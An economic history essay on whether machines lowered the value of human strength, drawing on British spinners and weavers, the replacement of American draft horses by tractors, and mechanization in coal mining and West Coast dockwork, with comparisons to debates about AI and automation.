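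Goldin and Sokoloff also considered whether women's pay rose because women needed more compensation than men to work in unpleasant factories. They used firm size as a rough measure of bad conditions, and the results did not support the idea. In 1832 a firm with twice as many workers paid both men and women about 2 percent more, and in 1850 larger firms paid more only to men.

The American evidence mainly shows that factories created many jobs for people without much strength. This lowered the average value of strength across the economy, because more jobs paid little or nothing for it. But the evidence does not show that a farmer who needed a strong man in 1850 could hire one for less than in 1820.

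The sewing machine may be a better example of strength itself losing value. Marx wrote that in trades such as tailoring and shoemaking, girls and young women used mechanical power to break men's monopoly on the heavier work. They also drove many older women and young children out of the lighter work. The machine workers earned more than people sewing at home, while the better-off craftsmen who competed with the machines earned less than before. However, Marx gives no wages for strong and weak workers in the same job, and the craftsmen's skill was losing value too.

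### The loss of hand spinning

While mills were raising women's relative pay in the American Northeast, in Britain they were destroying hand spinning, the largest source of paid manufacturing work for women. Before mechanization, it could take up to ten spinners to supply one weaver with yarn, as Burnette notes, and men did not spin. Schneider (2026), in *A Historical Episode of Job-Destroying Technology*, estimates that hand spinning employed about 700,000 people in 1770, or 8 percent of the British population. Humphries and Schneider (2018), in *Stranded spinsters*, calculated that Britain may have needed more than 500,000 full-time spinners by 1750.

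Spinners never earned much. In 1715 the wool merchant John Haynes claimed that a woman spinning fine worsted yarn made 1 shilling 5 pence a week, and one spinning stocking yarn could make 2 shillings 6 pence. Haynes was arguing for a branch of the trade and may have exaggerated. In the 1740s and 1750s, the Essex cloth manufacturer Thomas Griggs reckoned that spinning cost 7 pence for a pound of the coarsest yarn and up to 3 shillings for a pound of the finest, which took far longer to make.

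Historians disagree about whether spinners' wages rose before the machines arrived. Robert Allen argues that they did, and that expensive labor made it worthwhile to invent and use spinning machines in Britain first. Humphries and Schneider, in *Spinning the Industrial Revolution*, collected spinners' pay from business accounts, workhouses and diaries and found no substantial rise. Spinners' pay moved with that of other women. They often depended on a single yarn merchant for work, so he could hold their pay down. If Humphries and Schneider are right, low pay protects workers from automation no more than high pay does, since machines replaced spinners whose pay was already low.

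Factory workers in the 1790s earned roughly twice what hand spinners had averaged over the century. But few hand spinners could take those jobs. The factories offered fewer jobs, mostly in Lancashire and the Peak District, while hand spinners worked at home all over the country. By 1851 factory spinning employed less than 1 percent of the population, and more than half of its workers were men and boys. That left about 7.5 percent of the population needing other work.

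Britain kept no unemployment statistics, so Schneider compared descriptions of women's work in the same places over time. The agricultural writer Arthur Young reported work for women almost everywhere he visited around 1770, and spinning in more than 40 percent of the places that can be matched with later records. By 1834, when a royal commission on poor relief surveyed parishes, none of those places reported spinning, and half had little or irregular work for women. Of the 1,563 parishes that answered, 34 percent reported little or irregular work for women and 14 percent none.

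These reports can't separate the effect of spinning machines from that of falling demand for women's work on farms, though some parishes mentioned the end of spinning without being asked. The two losses made each other worse. Women had spun in the months when farms didn't need them, so the end of spinning left them without work for much of the year. *Technological unemployment in the British industrial revolution* (2023), an earlier version of Schneider's research, dates the damage from the 1780s to at least the mid-1830s, longer than most working lives at the time.

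The spinning machines replaced the spinner's trained fingers. Her strength mattered very little, because a wheel needed hardly any force. The same inventions could raise women's pay near a mill and eliminate their main source of income a hundred miles away, so a national average of men's and women's wages is a poor measure of the price of either strength or dexterity.

### The handloom weavers

Cheap machine-made yarn at first helped weavers, many of them men in the north of England. Spinning had been the bottleneck, and now they had all the yarn they could use. Factory spinning machines complemented their work until power looms began to replace it.

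Handloom weavers' pay then fell further than that of almost any other large group of workers. Eric Hobsbawm reports in *The Age of Revolution* (1962) that the average handloom weaver in Bolton earned 33 shillings a week in 1795, 14 shillings in 1815, and 5 shillings and 6 pence from 1829 to 1834. That is a fall of 83 percent in less than forty years. Bolton specialized in fine cloth, so its weavers probably earned more than most at the start.

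The timing suggests that the power loom did not cause all of the fall in handloom weavers' pay. Edward Baines's 1835 history of the cotton industry gives totals of 2,400 power looms in Britain in 1813, 14,150 in 1820 and about 100,000 in 1833. More than two-thirds of the fall in weekly pay in Bolton came before 1815, when power looms were still rare. In *The Handloom Weavers* (1969), Duncan Bythell blames much of the early decline on overcrowding. Plain weaving was easy to learn, the good years had drawn many people into it, and more kept coming after pay began to drop.

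Weavers were also slow to leave the trade. The wage historian George Henry Wood estimated that Britain had about 240,000 handloom cotton weavers in both 1820 and 1830, but only around 43,000 in 1850. Their pay was collapsing during the 1820s, but someone counting only jobs would have seen no sign of trouble.

Ure described hand weaving as muscular work, but the weavers probably lost income because their craft had lost its value, not because strength had. Farm laborers relied more on strength, yet their average day wage fell by only about 10 percent between the 1810s and the 1840s, while weavers' pay in Bolton fell by about 60 percent between 1815 and the early 1830s. A strong weaver could still work for a farmer or a railway builder, though he might have to move, and he would have earned less as a laborer than weavers did in 1795.

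### Wages and output per worker

The weavers are an extreme case, but British wages in general grew slowly during these decades. In *Engels' Pause*, Robert Allen (2009) calculated that output per worker rose by 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages (adjusted for the cost of living) rose by only 12 percent. From 1840 to 1900, output per worker rose by 90 percent and real wages by 123 percent. Allen named the slow period after Friedrich Engels, who described the poverty of English workers in 1845.

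In Allen's explanation, new technology raised the demand for capital, and profits took a growing share of national income. Capitalists saved and invested part of those profits, but it took decades to build enough machines, buildings and railways to equip the workforce. Once they had, the demand for labor caught up and wages grew quickly. If this is right, workers as a group may have to wait two generations for the gains from a new technology, even when it eventually makes them much richer.

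Other economic historians dispute the size and cause of the lag. Gregory Clark (2005) used builders' wages and a new price index to argue that real wages grew faster than earlier estimates had shown, and Allen replied that Clark's index understated the cost of living. Nicholas Crafts (2022), in *Slow Real Wage Growth during the Industrial Revolution*, accepts that wages lagged behind productivity when measured by what workers could buy, but finds that they roughly kept pace when measured by the prices of what workers produced. The two measures can differ if, say, cloth gets cheaper and food doesn't. An employer may then pay workers the same share of revenue as before, while a worker who spends most of his wage on bread gains little. Crafts therefore finds that labor's share of national income changed little, and he attributes slow wage growth to modest productivity growth.

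We can learn little about strength from either view, because an average wage mixes strong and weak workers, and an average for men leaves out the lost earnings of women who used to spin. Humphries and Schneider argue that many families came to depend on the husband's pay before it was high enough to support them, and that this helps explain the rising cost of poor relief. A household could therefore become poorer even as the man's real wage rose.

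### Fewer artisans, more operatives and clerks

Mechanization changed which skills American manufacturers wanted. *Technical Change and the Relative Demand for Skilled Labor* (Katz and Margo, 2014) found that artisans' share of manufacturing workers fell between 1850 and 1910, while the shares of machine operatives and white-collar workers grew.

Katz and Margo trace this to machines that each performed one step of production. An artisan could make a whole product with hand tools, while an operative ran one machine and passed the half-finished product to the next operative. Operatives still needed skill, but they could learn it faster than an apprentice learned a trade. A factory also needed a few people to install and repair the machines. At one sewing machine factory that the US Bureau of Labor studied in the 1890s, three of 57 workers made dies and kept the machines in order, and at $2.50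 a day they were among the better paid. As factories grew and sold over longer distances, owners hired more managers and clerks.

Steam power alone does not seem to have changed whom manufacturers hired. Factories that used steam employed more unskilled labor, but the link largely disappeared when Katz and Margo compared factories of the same size. Larger factories divided the work more finely and were more likely to use steam. This matches what Goldin and Sokoloff found in shoemaking, where unskilled workers replaced artisans before machines did.

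Outside manufacturing, the pattern was different. Across the whole American economy, the share of workers in low-skill jobs fell, mainly because so many people left farm labor. The share in middle-skill jobs held steady, and the share in professional and managerial jobs grew. White-collar workers' pay advantage rose modestly between 1820 and 1880 as their numbers grew, so demand for them must have outpaced supply. Laborers, who depended most on strength, did not fall far behind white-collar workers in pay over the same period, while steam engines spread through American industry.

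## Draft horses and the tractor

The number of horses also grew while steam engines spread. American farms had 4.3 million horses and mules in 1840 and 21.6 million in 1900, according to census counts in the US Department of Agriculture's *Horses and Mules*. By 1959, American farms had fewer than 3 million.

A draft horse's work was valued almost entirely for muscle. Its owner paid for feed, shelter and care instead of a wage, and had a financial reason to keep the horse only while its work was worth more than that upkeep. The horse's price reflected the expected surplus over its remaining working years. Horse prices are therefore a cleaner measure of the value of muscle than most wages.

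### Why canals and railroads needed horses

A horse towing a canal boat can move about 50 times as much cargo as a horse pulling a cart. If the amount of freight had stayed the same, England's canals would have put most of its cart horses out of work from the 1750s on. But cheaper transport led people to ship far more goods. It is unclear whether the canal routes ended up employing more horses than before, but the country did not need fewer overall.

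Railroads were a more direct threat because locomotives did the same work as horses. In early 1830, 29 coaches a day ran between Liverpool and Manchester, but by 1833 only one did. Passengers and freight still had to get to and from stations, however, and the number of horses working in transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901, by the historian F. M. L. Thompson's figures. Locomotives replaced horses over long distances but increased demand for them over short ones, much as spinning machines helped handloom weavers until the power loom arrived.

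The internal combustion engine was small enough to do the horse's work on streets and in fields, and it replaced city horses first. Olmstead and Rhode (2001) report in *Reshaping the Landscape* that the number of horses off farms in the United States fell from 3.45 million in 1910 to 2.13 million in 1920 and 380,000 in 1925.

### What early tractors could not do

Farm horses lasted longer because they did many different jobs. The gasoline tractors of the 1900s were huge and could plow and harrow, but they couldn't weed between rows of growing crops or power the equipment they towed. In a 1915 sales booklet, the tractor maker International Harvester told farmers they would always have to keep some horses for light jobs.

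That was a fair description of the tractors of 1915. Olmstead and Rhode trace how later designs took over the remaining tasks one by one. The Bull of 1913 was the first small, agile tractor, and Henry Ford's Fordson of 1917 was the first to be mass-produced. The Farmall of 1924 could drive between rows of growing corn or cotton, and it had a power takeoff, a rotating shaft that let the engine run the implement behind it. Rubber tires, which one manufacturer introduced in 1932, let tractors haul loads and travel between scattered fields. Within six years, 95 percent of new American tractors had them. By the early 1940s, most farms no longer needed horses.

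In the meantime, many farmers kept both draft animals and a tractor. A farmer who still needed a team for one essential task had to feed it all year, and might as well use it for others. In 1940, 53 percent of farms had horses or mules but no tractor, 19 percent had both, and under 5 percent had a tractor and no animals. The economist Daniel Gross concludes that the tractor's spread remained limited until it could do a wider range of tasks, and that the number of uses for a new technology matters as well as the number of users.

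### How fast the horses disappeared

The table sets the census counts beside Olmstead and Rhode's figures for tractors.

| Year | Horses and mules on farms | Change since previous row | Tractors' share of farm pulling power | Farms with a tractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 25.2 million | | 11% | 4% |
| 1930 | 18.9 million | −25% | 40% | 14% |
| 1940 | 13.9 million | −26% | 65% | 23% |
| 1950 | 7.6 million | −45% | 88% | 47% |
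| 1959 | 3.0 million | −61% | 97% (1960) | 72% |

The farm census counted about 246,000 tractors in 1920 and 4.69 million in 1954, by which time they outnumbered horses and mules (Southeast AgNet, 2026).

Some popular accounts describe a much faster decline. Andy Jones, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, says in his short talk *Horses* (December 2025) that 90 percent of American horses disappeared between 1930 and 1950. He uses the figure to argue that a machine can improve steadily for a long time and then suddenly replace what it competes with. Another account says the number of horses had fallen 70 percent from its peak by 1950 and 85 percent by 1960.

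The second account is right, or very nearly. The number of horses and mules fell by 60 percent between 1930 and 1950. Horses alone also fell by 60 percent, from 13.5 million to 5.4 million, according to the US Department of Agriculture's *Specified Livestock on Farms by Age and Sex Groups*. Including city horses would not make Jones's figure correct either, because nearly all of them had gone by 1925. From 1920 the fall was 70 percent by 1950 and 88 percent by 1959, so the estimate of 85 percent by 1960 is slightly too low. A fall of 90 percent is about right for the four decades after the 1918 peak of 26.7 million, but Jones has it happening in two.

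The error matters for his argument. Farms lost between 4.7 and 6.3 million animals in each period in the table, and the percentages grew mainly because fewer horses remained. The decline looks long and fairly even, although the decisions behind it came much faster.

### Prices fell first, and then breeding stopped

Olmstead and Rhode show that, adjusted for inflation, a mature horse was worth less than half as much in 1925 as in 1915. Tractor prices were also falling steeply (Ford cut the Fordson from $625 to $395 in January 1922), and horse prices fell almost as fast. This is by far the clearest fall in the price of muscle so far, though a farming slump in the early 1920s also contributed.

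Horse prices fell even where tractors were rare. In Kentucky, Tennessee, Alabama and Mississippi, only 1.3 percent of farms had a tractor in 1925, but horse prices there had halved since 1920. Horses traded in a national market, so animals that northern farms and cities no longer needed competed with southern ones. Tractor dealers in California took horses as trade-ins and shipped them to the South. A machine can therefore lower the price of muscle power in places it has not reached, provided that the animals it replaces can be moved there.

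Cheap horses and cheap feed slowed the adoption of the tractor. Tractors themselves made feed cheaper, because they raised farm output and needed no hay. Earlier researchers had compared the cost of horse and tractor work in particular years, found little difference, and wondered why either prevailed. Olmstead and Rhode argue that horses looked competitive because their price had fallen enough to keep the cost of horse work close to that of tractor work.

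Breeders responded quickly. Olmstead and Rhode divide the price of a mature horse by the cost of raising one and call the ratio "Dobbin's q", after a measure economists use for investment in general. When the ratio is below 1, buying an existing horse is cheaper than raising a new one. A lasting 10 percent drop in the ratio reduced the number of colts, relative to all horses, by roughly 7 to 9 percent. By 1931 breeders were raising only half of the 1.3 million colts a year needed to keep the population steady. The average age of draft animals rose from about 9 years in 1923 to more than 12.5 in 1935.

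From the mid-1920s on, horses made up only 15 to 30 percent of the new power that farmers were adding, except in the worst years of the Depression. More than 20 million horses and mules were still at work in 1925, but farmers' investments already showed that the animals would be replaced. Jones's claim of a sudden change fits the investment figures much better than the number of animals.

The last horses also did little work, which the counts don't show. In a 1956 survey reported in *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (Csorba, 1959), about two-thirds of the farms that still worked their animals did so on fewer than ten days a year. Most of these farms were small, and by then animals were most numerous in the South, where labor was cheap and a few acres of cotton or tobacco couldn't pay for a tractor.

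Replacing horses with tractors helped some people and hurt others. Steckel and White (2012), in *Engines of Growth*, estimate that mechanizing farm production raised American GDP by more than 8 percent. Some 79 million acres that had grown feed for farm animals could now grow food for people. But the extra crops probably lowered the prices farmers received between the wars, and Olmstead and Rhode estimate that by 1960 tractors had removed the need for about 1.7 million farm workers. Nearly half of the labor that tractors saved in 1944 would have gone to looking after animals. Grooms and stable hands did work that complemented the horses' work, so it lost its value when tractors replaced the horses.

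### Why comparative advantage did not save the horse

Economists often answer fears about automation with the principle of comparative advantage. Even a worker who is worse than a machine at everything is relatively better at something, and the two produce more together if each does what it is relatively best at. An example with a horse shows what this principle does and does not guarantee.

Suppose a horse can plow 1 acre or haul 5 ton-miles of freight in a day (one ton-mile is a ton moved one mile), and a tractor can plow 5 acres or haul 50 ton-miles. The tractor is better at both jobs. But in the time each takes to plow an acre, the horse could haul 5 ton-miles and the tractor could haul 10, so the horse has the comparative advantage in plowing.

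A farmer with one horse and one tractor has 3 acres to plow every day and rents out spare capacity for hauling. If the tractor works alone, it plows for three-fifths of the day and hauls 20 ton-miles in the time left. If the horse plows one of the acres, the tractor can haul 30 ton-miles. The horse therefore adds 10 ton-miles a day, twice what it could haul itself.

Suppose the horse costs $1 a day to keep and adds 10 ton-miles of hauling a day. At 15 cents a ton-mile, that hauling is worth $1.50, so the farmer keeps the horse. As tractors and trucks spread, the price drops to 7 cents. The horse still has its comparative advantage and still adds 10 ton-miles, but these are now worth 70 cents, so the farmer saves 30 cents a day by getting rid of it. Comparative advantage determines which job the horse should do if the farmer keeps it, but the farmer gains from keeping it only if its work is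 worth more than its upkeep.

Cheaper feed helps only up to a point, because it doesn't lower the cost of the stable, the vet or the farmer's time. If feed makes up half of the dollar and its price halves, as the real price of hay roughly did between 1910 and 1930, upkeep drops to 75 cents, which is still more than 70.

A better machine can even make the horse more productive in physical terms. If a new tractor hauls 100 ton-miles a day but plows no faster, each acre the horse plows frees the tractor to haul 20 ton-miles instead of 10. The horse's work is worth more in money only if the price of hauling falls by less than half. For a human wor, wages correspond to the value of the horse's output, and the cost of living corresponds to its upkeep. Comparative advantage does not guarantee that wages stay above the cost of living.

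### Leontief's warning and the replies

The economist Wassily Leontief made the horse a standard example in debates about automation. In a 1983 chapter for the National Academy of Engineering, reprinted by the website Fabius Maximus (2015), he predicted that computers would reduce the role of human workers as tractors had reduced the role of horses. He thought wage cuts could delay this, just as smaller rations of oats could have delayed the switch to tractors, but not indefinitely, because machines would keep improving and wages and rations can fall only so far.

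Leontief also warned against taking comfort from productivity statistics. In *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?* (1979), he pointed out that if a farm's harvest stays constant while tractors replace its horses, the harvest per horse rises until the last horse is gone. Output per worker can likewise rise while workers become less useful.

Leontief's forecast has fared badly so far. American unemployment passed 10 percent in 1982 and has generally been far lower since. Leontief explained why earlier machines had raised wages. Engines replaced muscle but needed people to guide them, which made workers' mental abilities more valuable, whereas horses had only their muscle to offer.

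The economic historians Joel Mokyr, Chris Vickers and Nicolas Ziebarth used comparative advantage to argue in 2015 that most workers would still have useful tasks in a far more automated economy. Brad DeLong, in *What would "peak human" look like?*, replied that someone could have said the same of horses a century earlier. In his view, people have kept their value because every machine, from the potter's wheel to the jet engine, needed a human brain to control it, and AI may end that need. The two positions are closer than they seem, because Mokyr and his co-authors accept that the government may need to supplement some workers' wages, and a task can be useful, as the horse's plowing was, without paying enough to live on.

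*What About The Horses?* (Tabarrok, 2025) gives better reasons to expect people to do well. One is that engines were close to perfect substitutes for horses, meaning they were better by about the same factor at every task. AI is far better than people at some tasks and barely better, or worse, at others. The history of the tractor weakens this point. For about thirty years tractors were excellent at plowing and useless for weeding corn, but engineers then removed the difference, so how well a machine substitutes for a worker can change within the worker's career.

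Jones's account of his own job raises the same issue. In 2024 he and other early employees at Anthropic answered about 4,000 questions a month from new hires. That December the company's AI model, Claude, began answering some of them, and six months later he was getting 80 percent fewer questions. Answering them was only part of his job, so he was like a horse that no longer plowed but still did other work. How his value changed depended on how soon AI could do the rest.

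Tabarrok's stronger argument about technology and capital is that technical progress raises what people produce because they can use new machines. Farmers earn a living despite low food prices because each of them now grows so much with machines such as the tractor, which a horse can't drive. This is broadly true, although some inventions did make horses more productive. Canals multiplied the load a horse could move, and selective breeding made farm horses heavier and stronger in the late nineteenth century. Those gains stopped mattering once a tractor gave farmers a better return than another horse and something for it to pull. An employer could face the same choice between better tools for a person and a system that works without one. Tabarrok's argument depends on the tools remaining a good investment.

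Ownership is a sharper difference between people and horses. Horses never owned the tractors, but people own the machines, and Tabarrok expects them to spend some of the gains on things that other people make or do. However, the people who own AI may not be the people whose work it replaces, and DeLong asks what would happen to those who own nothing if their work was no longer worth the cost of keeping them. Tabarrok names two developments that would undermine his argument. One is moderately expensive robots with human-like intelligence, which could take many jobs without making the economy much richer. The other is AI-made status goods, perhaps in virtual worlds, that people buy instead of one another's goods and services.

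People can also vote, which is why Leontief wrote in 1979 that "human beings are not horses." He later joked that if horses had joined a political party, Congress would have found the money to put 20 million of them out to pasture. He wanted governments to shorten working hours and supplement wages. Votes may matter especially because the human population doesn't shrink to fit demand as the horse population did. Breeders stopped raising colts, and most of the horses that left farms in 1940 did not go to slaughter. If demand for human work fell as far, the pay, hours and jobs of people already alive would have to adjust.

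Finally, people want the company and attention of other people, and will pay for them even when a machine could do the job. Tabarrok's example is tipping servers in restaurants. But this kind of demand can be small compared with the demand it replaces, as it was for horses. In 1999 the United States had 5.3 million horses, nearly all for recreation, about a fifth as many as the horses and mules on its farms in 1918.

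## Coal loaders and dockworkers: heavy work under strong unions

American coal miners and dockworkers did some of the heaviest work in the country. Both had strong unions when machines began to take over the lifting, and both unions accepted the machines in return for a share of the savings. The men who kept their jobs went on to earn considerably more, although the work needed much less muscle. Employers might have been paying them for their skill with the new machines, or because their unions could shut down the industry by striking. Union contracts list pay for each job, so they help to distinguish between these explanations.

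### Loading coal with a shovel

In an underground mine, men cut a slot under the coal seam and blasted the coal loose. A loader then shoveled it into a mine car, and the company usually paid him by the ton. This rewarded strength and stamina about as directly as any wage could, though he also had to prop up the roof and judge whether it was safe.

Mines mechanized loading later than cutting. By 1913 machines cut half of the country's soft (bituminous) coal, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Bituminous Coal Mine Operators and United Mine Workers of America* (1973), but men still loaded nearly all of it by hand. The pit-car loader of the early 1920s was a conveyor that carried coal from near the mine floor to the top of the car. Men still shoveled, but they no longer lifted the coal as high. The mobile loading machine, which had almost entirely replaced the pit-car loader by 1951,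 picked up the coal itself. The continuous miner, which arrived in 1948, cut and loaded coal in one operation.

In 1941 a ten-man crew at a Colorado mine, using one loading machine and two shuttle cars, averaged about 375 tons a shift, according to *Hot War to Cold War* in the trade magazine Coal Age. The national average that year was 5.2 tons a day per worker, counting all mine employees.

The table combines Bureau of Mines figures from the National Mining Association's *Growth of the Bituminous Coal Mining Industry in the United States* (2016) with union pay rates for Appalachian mines from the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

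| Year | Underground coal loaded by machine | Tons per worker per day | Workers | Underground laborer, hourly pay | Loading-machine operator, hourly pay | Operator's premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1933 | 12% | 4.8 | 419,000 | $0.55 | $0.73 | 33% |
| 1940 | 35% | 5.2 | 439,000 | $0.82 | $1.09 | 32% |
| 1950 | 69% | 6.8 | 416,000 | $1.81 | $2.15 | 19% |
| 1960 | 86% | 12.8 | 169,000 | $3.00 | $3.34 | 11% |
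| 1970 | 97% | 18.8 | 140,000 | $4.25 | $4.59 | 8% |

Some of these figures are uncertain. For 1923, the peak year, the Bureau of Mines counted 705,000 workers, while the Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 657,000 production workers. The Bureau of Mines also changed its method of counting in 1946. The National Coal Heritage Area in West Virginia says that machines loaded 2 percent of the state's coal in 1935 and 99 percent in 1955. The second figure looks high, since the national share in 1955 was 85 percent.

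Loading machines did not cause the first wave of job losses. About 210,000 jobs had disappeared by 1930, when machines loaded only a tenth of underground coal. Output per worker rose slowly during the 1930s, partly because the union won a cut in the working day from eight hours to seven in 1934. The large gains in output per worker came after the Second World War.

### The bargain of 1950

John L. Lewis, the president of the United Mine Workers, faced a shrinking market as customers switched to oil. According to John David in the *West Virginia Encyclopedia*, Lewis decided in the late 1940s to use the union's power to encourage mechanization, and accepted that there would be fewer miners, earning higher wages. The major coal companies formed an association to bargain with him. The two sides negotiated the 1950 contract and later ones on the understanding that the union would not resist machines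 and would get a share of the proceeds.

The immediate terms were modest. Miners got a raise of 70 cents a day, about 5 percent, and companies raised their payments to the union's welfare and retirement fund from 20 to 30 cents a ton, as the New Zealand Press Association reported in *Settlement of Strike*. The payment rose to 40 cents in 1952. Because companies paid by the ton, the fund's income fell when customers switched to oil but not when machines replaced miners.

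Coal companies could afford the larger raises that followed because machines increased each worker's output. In 1950 a common day wage underground was $14.75 and the average worker produced 6.77 tons a day, so wages came to about $2.18 a ton. By 1960 the same job paid $24.25, but output had risen to 12.83 tons, so wages came to $1.89 a ton. Daily pay rose by 64 percent while the wage cost of a ton fell by 13 percent. *The Breakdown of Labor's Social Contract*, published in *Dissent*, reports that the agreement worked as Lewis intended for a decade, with coal prices staying stable even though production fell by 20 percent.

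High wages also gave companies a reason to mechanize. English stone-breakers had kept their work because they cost less than a machine, whereas Lewis was deliberately raising hand loaders' pay above the cost of loading by machine.

Employment in coal mining fell by 59 percent between 1950 and 1960, a loss of about 246,000 jobs. By a rough calculation, higher productivity accounts for between two-thirds and five-sixths of the loss, and lower sales account for the rest. At 1960 productivity, mining as much coal as in 1950 would have taken about 210,000 workers, which is 205,000 fewer than in 1950. At 1950 productivity, mining the smaller output of 1960 would have taken about 335,000 workers, or 165,000 more than companies actually employed.

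Loading machines didn't cause all of that, because surface mining was also growing and produced more than twice as much coal per worker. If companies had kept loading by hand, coal would have cost more and oil would probably have taken more of its customers. Some of the jobs would have disappeared even without the bargain.

### What employers were paying miners for

Machine operators' pay premium over laborers shrank from 33 percent in 1933 to 8 percent in 1970, as the machines spread. It should have grown if skill with machines had been the main reason for miners' high pay. From late 1943 to 1970 the gap was exactly $2.72 a day, because the union won the same dollar raise for nearly everyone underground.

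The skill may have become more valuable than the contract wages suggest. *Major Changes In Capital Goods Used In Underground Production Of Bituminous Coal* (1968) concluded that the machines needed fewer but better-trained men. Yet operators of the continuous miner earned the same as operators of the older loading machine until 1966, when they got an extra 32 cents a day. The union and the companies did not begin to widen the pay scale until 1971. By late 1973, the top underground grade, which included continuous-miner operators, earned 18 percent more than the lowest.

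Equal raises also reduced the premium for strength among men who still shoveled, even in parts of a mine that had no machines. Suppose one loader earned $8 a day at the tonnage rate and a weaker man earned $6, a gap of 33 percent. Under the terms in force from April 1959, each man received his tonnage earnings, another ninth of them, and a flat $14.25 a day. The stronger man would have made $23.14 and the weaker $20.92, a gap of only 11 percent.

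The premium for going underground shrank in the same way. An underground laborer earned 21 percent more per day than a surface laborer in 1933 and 4 percent more in 1966. The danger and discomfort of working underground probably did not fall that much relative to surface work.

Bargaining power explains this pattern better than strength or machine skill does. Laborers got the largest percentage raises in the same years that companies were cutting jobs fastest. But the union also needed gains in output per worker to bargain over. Without them, the same raises would have made coal more expensive and driven away more customers.

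### The miners who lost their jobs

The union took much longer to win protection for the men whom machines replaced. In 1966 it asked companies to offer laid-off miners the first vacancies at their other mines in the same district, and the companies refused. The 1968 contract let miners carry their seniority between a company's mines within a union district. By then employment had fallen 69 percent since 1950.

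Displaced miners could also be denied a pension. Before 1965 a miner needed 20 years of service within the 30 years before he applied, and he could not draw a pension until he was 60. A man who started at 20 and lost his job at 45 had worked for 25 years, but at 60 only 15 of those years counted. The retirement fund's trustees loosened the rule in 1965, but kept it for men who had already left the industry unless they returned for at least a year. In 1973 a court approved a settlement that eased the requirements for some of those excluded, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that about 17,000 miners and widows were likely to benefit.

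Even miners who qualified for a pension lost income when coal sales fell. The trustees cut the monthly payment from $100 to $75 in 1961 and did not restore it to $100 until late 1965.

Some displaced miners probably found work in mines that paid less than the union rate. In the 1958 contract, companies promised to buy coal only from mines whose pay and conditions were as good as the union's. The union would have had little reason to ask for this if lower-paying mines had been rare.

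Black miners lost their jobs faster than white miners. The historian Ronald Lewis argues in *Black Coal Miners in America* (1987) that companies had concentrated Black men in hand loading and then gave most of the machine jobs to white men. Strength lost its value for both groups, but white loaders had a better chance of moving to a machine. The union's equal pay scale helped only the miners who could get a job covered by it.

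McDowell County, West Virginia, shrank from 98,887 people at the 1950 census to 50,666 at the 1970 census, and Harlan County, Kentucky, shrank from 71,751 to 37,370. These losses include miners' families, shopkeepers and young people who left without ever working in a mine, so they are a better measure of the counties' decline than of what happened to the miners.

Falling sales caused more of the job losses in some states than in others. In Pennsylvania, soft-coal employment dropped from 110,326 in 1948 to 37,337 in 1959, according to the state's Department of Environmental Protection. Pennsylvania's output halved over those years, a much steeper fall than the national one.

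### From sacks to containers

Until the 1960s, longshoremen handled most general cargo piece by piece, a method known as break-bulk. They piled sacks, boxes and barrels onto a board or into a sling, and a winch lifted the load into the ship. Men in the hold then stowed each piece by hand, which took judgment as well as strength. Waterfront Action's *The Mechanization and Modernization Agreement* describes the pride skilled longshoremen took in a tight stow, which used all the space and kept cargo from shifting at sea.

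The handling of some cargo changed earlier. Unloading a ship full of bagged sugar took five gangs seven ten-hour shifts, or 6,650 hours of labor. Shippers began sending sugar loose in 1942, and conveyor belts cut the work to 1,000 hours.

The container did the same for goods that can't be poured. A shipper packs a large steel box once, often far from the port, and a crane moves it on or off the ship without anyone touching the contents. Waterfront Action puts the longshore work on a ship at 11,088 hours before containers and about 850 after, a fall of 92 percent. *Estimating the Effects of the Container Revolution on World Trade* (Bernhofen, El-Sahli and Kneller, 2016) reports that European ports handled 1.7 tons per hour of dock labor in 1965 and 30 tons around 1970. Both comparisons overstate the labor saved over the whole journey, because someone still has to pack and unpack the container.

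### The Mechanization and Modernization Agreement

On the US West Coast, the longshoremen's union had used its bargaining power to write detailed work rules. Some limited a sling load to 2,100 pounds. Others required men to set cargo down on the pier and restack it before it went aboard. Each hatch commonly had eight men in the hold, four of whom rested while the other four worked.

In October 1960 the union gave up most of these rules. The Pacific Maritime Association's *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960) let employers use labor-saving machines, stop handling cargo twice and order bigger loads where methods had changed. The basic gang was to include four men in the hold, with two more for unloading by hand and four more for loading by hand. Employers could not make an individual work at an onerous pace.

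In return, employers paid $5 million a year for five and a half years, which brought the fund to $29 million with an earlier $1.5 million. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Pacific Longshore Industry, 1934-65* (1966) sets out what the money was for:

- If machines reduced the available work, the fund would top up men's pay to the equivalent of 35 hours a week. It would not do so if trade declined.
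- A man with 25 years of service would get $7,920 when he retired at 65, or could retire from 62 and draw the same sum over three years.
- The fund also paid death and disability benefits, and employers agreed not to lay men off because of the machines.

Only fully registered longshoremen had a claim on the fund. Partly registered men and casual workers ranked below them and took whatever jobs were left each day.

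Employers probably got the better deal. FoundSF's *Mechanization on the Waterfront*, a local history, says the agreement saved the industry about $200 million between 1960 and 1966, roughly seven times what employers paid into the fund. Any estimate of the savings is less certain than the size of the fund, because it depends on a guess about how many hours of work the old rules would have required.

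### What dockworkers earned for strength, skill and control of the port

The West Coast contracts set extra pay for particular kinds of work. In June 1965 the basic rate was $3.38 an hour. Men in the hold who stowed packages of paper or pulp weighing 300 pounds or more got an extra 10 cents, or 3 percent. Shoveling earned an extra 20 cents, driving a crane 40 cents, and handling foul-smelling bones in bulk 80 cents. The extra for heavy packages had also been 10 cents in 1950, when it was 5 percent of the basic rate. Explicit pay for heavy work was therefore small before containers arrived, and it shrank as a percentage because it stayed the same while the basic rate rose. Much of the reward for strength may have been in the basic rate, which only men strong enough to do the job could earn.

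Crane drivers earned a 12 percent premium, so machine skills had some value, but the premium is too small to explain why dockworkers as a group became so well paid. Containers also strengthened the union's position. With containers, a shipload that used to take 11,088 hours of labor takes 850, so each hour of a strike holds up about 13 times as much cargo per worker. Wages also become a smaller share of the cost of moving cargo, so a raise costs an employer less.

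The union tested that position in 1971 and 1972 with a strike that closed the coast's ports for 134 days, mainly over who would pack and unpack containers. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Pacific Longshore Workers, August 1969–July 1975* (1974), the settlement guaranteed 36 hours of pay a week to fully registered men and 18 to partly registered men. Employers also agreed to pay a tax on containers that outsiders packed near the ports. Federal judges then struck down the tax and the union's claim to the packing work, and government wage controls cut the first-year raise from 72 cents to 42. The union could protect its members on the dock much better than it could keep control of work that moved inland.

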